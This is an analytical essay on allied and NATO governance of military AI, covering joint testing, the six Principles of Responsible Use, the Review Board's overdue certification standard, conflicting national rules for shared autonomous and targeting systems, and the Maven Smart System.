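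Stanley-Lockman offers some partial remedies. Two governments can draw up an annex listing exactly which technical information they will exchange, and begin with something fairly harmless, such as methods of writing software. They can also use federated learning, in which each country trains a shared model on its own data without sending the data to a central store. Norland could then improve its classifier with Estmark's snow pictures without collecting images that might show Estmark's border posts. But she cites an estimate that federated learning needed ten times as much spending on computing as ordinary training. Another option is artificial data with the same structure as the real data.

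Unequal spending is a harder problem to solve. The allies were spending less on military digitalisation than the United States, and Stanley-Lockman expected the gap to widen. Paying for each test helps a small country that cannot afford its own test range, but a country with little AI of its own will mostly be testing systems built by others. Experts are also scarce, and a ministry with only a few may not want to lend one to Washington.

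She also foresaw that EU countries might invest in European test facilities if joint testing became expensive. They have since gained a political reason to do so. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, finds that European allies are still adopting military AI unevenly, and urges them to build an entire AI ecosystem so that they can fight without American models. If Europeans also test their systems only in Europe, American forces will have fewer chances to examine them.

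In the Indo-Pacific, only Australia and New Zealand had access to the test agreements in 2021. Japan and South Korea had narrower arrangements for procurement or quality control, and could join the discussions of the AI Partnership for Defense. Progress there seems to have been slow. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging Washington to share models, write common standards and improve testing practice with allies including Japan and South Korea. It also called for an overhaul of the rules that stop Washington from sharing technology even with close allies.

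### The case for starting with logistics

Konaev and Chahal (2021), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, look for the subject least likely to cause disagreement among allies. They recommend beginning with logistics and sustainment, which means moving, supplying, repairing and caring for forces. Stanley-Lockman, whose proposal CSET published four months after theirs, looks instead for agreements that already exist.

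Much logistical work takes place away from combat, in conditions like a civilian company's, so armed forces can adapt commercial software. An error in a repair schedule usually does less harm than an error about a target, and testers can measure results against clear criteria. Konaev and Chahal also expect logistics AI to meet less public opposition than armed drones. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were already pursuing AI for logistics, and British and American military researchers had been developing partly autonomous supply convoys together since 2016. Konaev and Chahal recommend joint research, partnerships with companies, common standards for sharing non-sensitive data, and the use of logistics AI in multinational exercises.

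Logistics data, however, can quickly become sensitive. A repair schedule may be dull in peacetime, but in a war the enemy could use it to work out how many aircraft can fly. Stanley-Lockman makes a related point about disaster relief, the subject of a 2019 AI agreement between the Pentagon and Singapore. In practice, it is difficult to prevent software built for relief from being used for surveillance, even though relief work looks uncontroversial.

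Trust in logistics software may not carry over to more dangerous uses. An ally that has let American software order its spare parts has learned little about whether other American software can identify a tank. But it will have practised settling data rights and reporting faults with the Americans, so a logistics tool is a sensible first candidate for the pay-per-use tests that Stanley-Lockman wants.

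### NATO's testing plans and the state of data sharing

NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 includes a testing plan that resembles parts of Stanley-Lockman's proposal, though this does not show that she influenced it. The alliance wants to create "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape. It intends to use test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), through which NATO helps companies develop defence technology. Allied facilities should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and complies with the alliance's six Principles of Responsible Use from October 2021.

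NATO acknowledges that it needs to know more about which testers, laboratories and certification bodies are available, and it aims to produce a "baseline recommendation" of best practices. The plan's public text sets no deadline and does not oblige one ally to accept another's results, so Estmark could still insist on repeating every test that Norland had run. Members meanwhile write their own guidance, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is public, so allies can compare their methods with the American ones.

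NATO has made some practical progress on data sharing. NATO (2026) announced in August that its Maven Smart System, which brings military data together for commanders, had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. Officers from different countries can now work with the same software, but their governments still decide which data to put into it.

Allies have difficulty sharing even commercial data. According to Defense News (2026), Lynch told a conference in May that allies share it through exceptions and workarounds, and called for new rules on classification, contracts and the release of information. In November NATO (2026) and the US Space Force launched a marketplace meant to speed up purchases of commercial space data. Faster purchases will help less if allies still need an exception to share the data.

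Older military systems are a further obstacle. Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that the alliance had enough sensors to track many air threats but could not exploit them because their data sat in incompatible systems (Sherman, *NATO official*, 2025). NATO hopes to have an alliance-wide cloud by 2030 (AFCEA, *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology*, 2026).

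These officials complain about classification, contracts and old software, and hardly at all about ethics. This suggests that ethical disagreement is not the main obstacle to allies using AI together now, although it could matter more once data flows freely. The closest they come to a dispute over principle is about "sovereign" cloud services. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) finds little consensus within NATO on what "sovereign" means, and reports that these differences delay procurement and complicate interoperability.

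## NATO's common principles and what they leave to each country

Stanley-Lockman hoped NATO could help its members avoid disputes about what a shared word means, like the one over "sovereign" clouds. In August 2021 the alliance was about to publish its first AI strategy, which she expected to contain principles of responsible use. She thought several smaller allies might be waiting for those principles. A small ministry that wrote its own first might have to rewrite them later to match NATO's.

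Stanley-Lockman did not expect NATO to enforce anything, because it is a "non-regulatory body" whose members develop most of their technology nationally or in smaller groups. She thought its more distinctive contribution could be standards and training, because NATO had already used standards to work the law of armed conflict into operational practice.

The deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit made a similar point in November 2020, writing that principles and engineering could improve each other. If a government promises that people can switch a system off, designers have to build a way to do it, and their tests then help the government make its promise more precise.

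### Six principles, largely in American words

In October 2021 NATO and its members promised that the AI applications they develop or consider deploying will follow six Principles of Responsible Use. Each principle leaves much for national governments to decide.

| Principle | What the allies promise | What each country still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" | Which treaties bind it and how to interpret them |
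| Responsibility and accountability | To use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Who is responsible, and how closely that person must check the system |
| Explainability and traceability | To make AI appropriately understandable and open to review | How much explanation is enough |
| Reliability | To give each system explicit, well-defined uses, and test it within them throughout its life | What counts as a pass |
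| Governability | To be able to detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Who may order the shutdown |
| Bias mitigation | To take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | Which biases matter most |

Much of NATO's wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles, including the phrases "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "explicit, well-defined" uses. NATO's main addition is lawfulness, which the Pentagon treated as the basis of all its principles rather than as a separate one. The allies wrote down what they already shared, so the six principles leave out France's demand for national control over algorithms and data, the hardest of the differences that Stanley-Lockman had found.

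NATO calls the principles a baseline and links them to interoperability through "coherence". The idea seems to be that members will find each other's systems easier to understand and accept if they all ask the same questions while building them. But the principles do not override any national obligation, and a member can rely on its own certification procedures instead of NATO's.

Under this principle, Norland could define the intended use of its vehicle classifier as spotting military vehicles on its own roads in summer, test it in those conditions and truthfully call it reliable. The stated use would help Estmark by making clear that the certificate does not cover snow. But the principle gives Estmark no standard for judging whether finding 82 per cent of the vehicles in snow is good enough, and it does not require Norland to run the snow test.

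### A review board without power over members

NATO set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one expert, who can come from government, academia, industry or civil society. The Board's main task is to write toolkits and a certification standard. This would be a process standard, which sets out steps for a team to follow rather than a score for its system to reach.

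The Board has most influence over NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies (the NATO Enterprise). AI project leaders there must periodically assess their work against the principles, and will have to comply with the certification standard once the Board issues it. National governments can choose whether to use the Board's tools. NATO's published description of the Board gives it no power to inspect a member's system or halt one of NATO's own. Under the same description, the Board must not create "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

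The Board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. In May 2024, Nguyen's *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* still listed standards and toolkits among the Board's aims. NATO slides (2026) list the Board and a "Certification Standards Framework". NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard by December 2026, almost three years after the deadline.

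Matthew K. Johnson, then the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, said in autumn 2024 that his team and NATO had adapted an American toolkit to NATO's principles. The toolkit is an interactive checklist for people developing AI. He hoped such tools would lead to reciprocity, so that the Pentagon might not need to repeat the work if an ally had certified a model through a process aligned with the American one. But he also said that NATO's version was not public, Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. A restricted checklist may help officials, but it is less useful to the companies that the certification standard was also supposed to guide.

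In August 2025 NATO published a Data Quality Framework, which gives members common ways to measure whether data is accurate, complete and up to date, and guidance on tracking its origin. NATO presents the framework as consistent with the six principles but does not credit the Board with it. The Board's output is therefore hard to judge. It may have produced a good deal in private, but the public record consists mainly of its remit and a standard that is overdue.

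### What changed in 2024 and 2026

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, mainly because generative AI had spread quickly. It kept the six principles, added the plan for a shared testing landscape, and promised more standards, assessment templates and review processes. NATO now also thought it vital to use the new technologies "as soon as possible".

Members also agreed to measurable steps for adopting AI in their forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance sets targets for what each country should contribute. Stanley-Lockman had described this process as the main planning tool for many allies, so it is probably NATO's strongest influence over national forces. The revised strategy uses it to speed up the adoption of AI, while for responsible use members get templates and good practice.

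The *Alliance Digital Strategy* of 2026 continues in this direction. In 2024 NATO wanted to accelerate AI "in accordance with" the principles, and it now intends to accelerate AI in its digital services "with consideration for" them. An official who considers a principle and then sets it aside has met the 2026 wording but not the 2024 one. This may be loose drafting, because the strategy also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among the alliance's priorities. But its indicators of progress cover gains in effectiveness from AI and not whether AI projects follow the principles, although NATO plans to add more indicators. Neither the digital strategy nor the public summary of the 2024 revision mentions the Board.

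NATO's digital strategy is only advice for member states, but it becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks that NATO sets up for its operations. This provision currently adds little to responsible AI, because a duty to consider the principles is easy to meet, but it could eventually give the principles more force. Although NATO has no power to regulate how Norland builds a classifier, it could refuse to connect the classifier to a shared network until Norland produced a certificate. The drawback is that a commander might then have to do without useful software in an emergency because its owner had not finished the paperwork.

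### Why the same principles can lead to different practice

The principles apply to every kind of AI, from personnel software to the controls of an unmanned vehicle. In 2020, the Innovation Unit's deputy head distinguished AI for administration, where a failure poses little immediate danger, from AI for operations, where a failure may be critical. Logistics and intelligence tools fall in between. "Appropriately understandable" cannot mean the same thing for a payroll program and an armed drone, so somebody has to assess each use before the principle requires anything definite. Under the French guidelines, officials should do this by identifying a system's most critical functions and setting stricter requirements for them.

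Competent people can reach different conclusions in such assessments. Engineers from Airbus and the Fraunhofer institute, writing about a combat aircraft system that Germany was developing with France and Spain, identified eight main uses of AI in it. They considered three of them ethically "relatively uncritical": cyber security and resilience, operator training, and reducing costs over the system's life. Stanley-Lockman replies that the Pentagon would see some of the concerns here as relevant or even critical, because security and resilience help make AI reliable. Neither side rejects reliability as a principle, but they disagree about which parts of the system raise an ethical question. The engineers did not speak for the German government, but a ministry could easily make the same judgement.

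Stanley-Lockman therefore argues that implementation depends less on principles or tools than on the bodies that oversee them. She asks whether such a body can order a course of action or only recommend one. In 2021 she thought it was too early to compare allies on this point because most were still creating their committees and AI units.

The Board is weak by that test. It can only make recommendations to governments, and inside NATO it relies on project leaders to assess themselves. These leaders know their systems best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. Some allies have built their own structures. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, has appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers and publishes a report on how it is carrying out its policy. An ally with a question about a British system at least knows whom to ask. NATO's principles don't require other members to appoint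 similar officers.

The toolkit and the data framework both took work, so it would be unfair to call NATO's record the "ethics washing" that Stanley-Lockman warned about. The standard could easily be late because some thirty governments had to negotiate it while the technology kept changing. But with so little of the work public, an ally or a voter cannot easily tell whether NATO is slow or insincere. Stanley-Lockman suggests tying ethical risk assessment to the adoption of AI. A project would then have to pass the assessment to go ahead, which would give officials a practical reason to finish the standard.

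### Whose limits apply to a shared weapon

Even allies that apply the principles well may set different limits on the use of force. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Burak Oktenli (2026) argues that NATO has made machines compatible without settling whose limits apply when two countries use the machines together.

Suppose Estmark requires an officer to approve every strike, while Norland lets its drones attack any military vehicle inside a marked area. Estmark's radar detects a column of vehicles, the shared network passes the location to a Norland drone, and the drone attacks within seconds. Estmark has helped carry out a strike that its own rules forbid. Nobody has decided in advance who is responsible, and Oktenli sees three candidates: the country that owns the weapon, the country that supplied the data, and the commander whose network settings fixed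 the limit.

NATO's plan for autonomous systems applies the six principles to those that use AI, and NATO calls the principles a common baseline for trustworthiness and interoperability. Oktenli replies that the principles don't set thresholds, so two countries can each hold somebody accountable under their own rules and still disagree about whether a drone should have fired. He also rejects leaving the decision to the coalition commander, because such systems are meant to act faster than a commander can.

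As evidence that allies differ, he cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal weapons operating entirely without human control, and American policy, which permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". That German government left office in 2025, so the agreement is better evidence of how far allies can differ than of current German policy. Stanley-Lockman thought NATO might come to use the phrase "meaningful human control" for AI in general, but the United States rejects the phrase, according to Oktenli, and the six principles do not include it. NATO's researchers were still examining the idea in a report that GovCon Exec covered in January 2026.

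Oktenli wants each country to declare its limits in machine-readable form before it contributes to a shared system. The system would apply the strictest limit by default and record which one it had used, and allies would practise handling disagreements in exercises. This would keep Estmark from taking part in a strike it had forbidden. It would also make Norland's drones wait for an officer's approval during a mass attack, when the delay could lead to deaths. Norland might then withdraw its drones and use them under national command, leaving the coalition without the drones or the record. The strictest limit may also be hard to identify. If one ally insists on human approval and another accepts less risk to civilians, the system has to apply both rules.

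In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), Oktenli proposes that allies publish standard profiles of what their systems may do. He warns that enemies could exploit visible differences between allies' rules, and publishing the rules would make that easier. Allies could exchange the profiles in secret, but their parliaments would then find the profiles harder to check. He also proposes that allies agree on one tested procedure for halting any system in a combined force, whichever country owns it. This proposal has fewer drawbacks, and it would give the governability principle a definite meaning on a shared network.

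Oktenli concedes that the problem is not yet a crisis. He probably also overstates how well NATO has connected its members' machines, because much of its data is still in incompatible systems. And allies can settle questions of authority when a threat seems urgent enough. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, they agreed to turn the air policing mission over the Baltic states into an air defence mission. According to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, authority to engage now rests with NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who delegates it to the pilot. A pilot still makes the final decision, so this is not a precedent for autonomous weapons. But the governments chose one commander's authority over the strictest national rule, which is nearly the opposite of Oktenli's solution.

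### Whether decision support has the same problem

Stanley-Lockman excluded autonomous weapons, so Oktenli's case does not directly test her argument, but a similar conflict could arise in software that only advises. Allied Command Transformation is developing Next Generation Targeting, which would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 and more than halve the time between receiving information and making a decision. It would feed rules of engagement and "legal thresholds" into the automated system, while human judgement would remain "the ultimate authority".

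The designers still have to choose which country's rules the software follows. Suppose Norland's rules allow an attack on a bridge that civilians use if the military advantage is great enough, while Estmark's forbid it. If the software follows Norland's rules, Estmark's officers will see these bridges on their target list and can refuse to attack them. If it follows Estmark's rules, Norland's officers will never see the bridges and may not realise that the software has removed a lawful option.

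A human decision gives the allies a chance to catch such conflicts if the officers have time. If ten officers divide 1,000 targets over a twelve-hour shift, they have about seven minutes for each. That may be enough to notice a bridge, but perhaps not to work out why the software ranked it above a fuel depot. Allied Command Transformation expects the project to let smaller staffs check more targets, which would leave less time for each.

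Oktenli's machine-readable declarations could work better here than in autonomous weapons. The software could mark each target with the countries whose rules allow an attack, and the commander could assign the target to one of them, much as NATO commanders already work around national restrictions. No country would have to accept another's limits. Estmark might still object if its intelligence had put the bridge on the target list, so the allies would also need to agree on what they may do with each other's data. In its public description of the project, Allied Command Transformation does not explain how the project will handle conflicting national rules.

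### Maven in practice

NATO already uses a large decision-support system, the Maven Smart System. It acquired the system from the American company Palantir in 2025, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. All 32 members have access to it, as does everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that NATO expects to extend it to the whole NATO Enterprise. Forces News says Maven reached "initial operating capability" this year, whereas NATO dates its "full technical operational capability" to June. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the software meets its requirements but many staff are still learning to use it.

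More is public about Maven's security than about its ethics. NATO tested it in several exercises, and the alliance's Security Accreditation Board cleared it for the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, called this full authorisation to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". Security accreditation mainly protects the system and its information, and does not establish whether Maven's advice is biased or whether an officer can understand it. Under the Review Board's remit, Maven's managers should periodically assess it against the six principles. They may well have done so, but NATO's announcement mentions neither the principles nor an assessment.

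Maven can run different AI models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. A French officer could therefore use a French model, which would give France some of the control it wants, but the platform itself would still be American. The allies pledged in Ankara to make their AI models and other new capabilities interoperable, and ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that if the common standards rest on American software, interoperability will make Europeans dependent on it. A choice of models also makes reliability harder to establish, since a good test result with one model is little evidence that another is reliable. Two headquarters could ask Maven the same question and get different answers because they had chosen different models.

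David sees habit as the main obstacle. He told Forces News that admirals and generals support the system, but that a "frozen middle" of officers at about his own rank would rather keep using PowerPoint. He calls that attitude understandable but dangerous. Some of their reluctance may be reasonable if nobody has shown them how often Maven is wrong, or in what conditions. The Review Board aims, among other things, to build trust among the people who use AI in operations, and publishing an assessment of Maven would be a good way to start.
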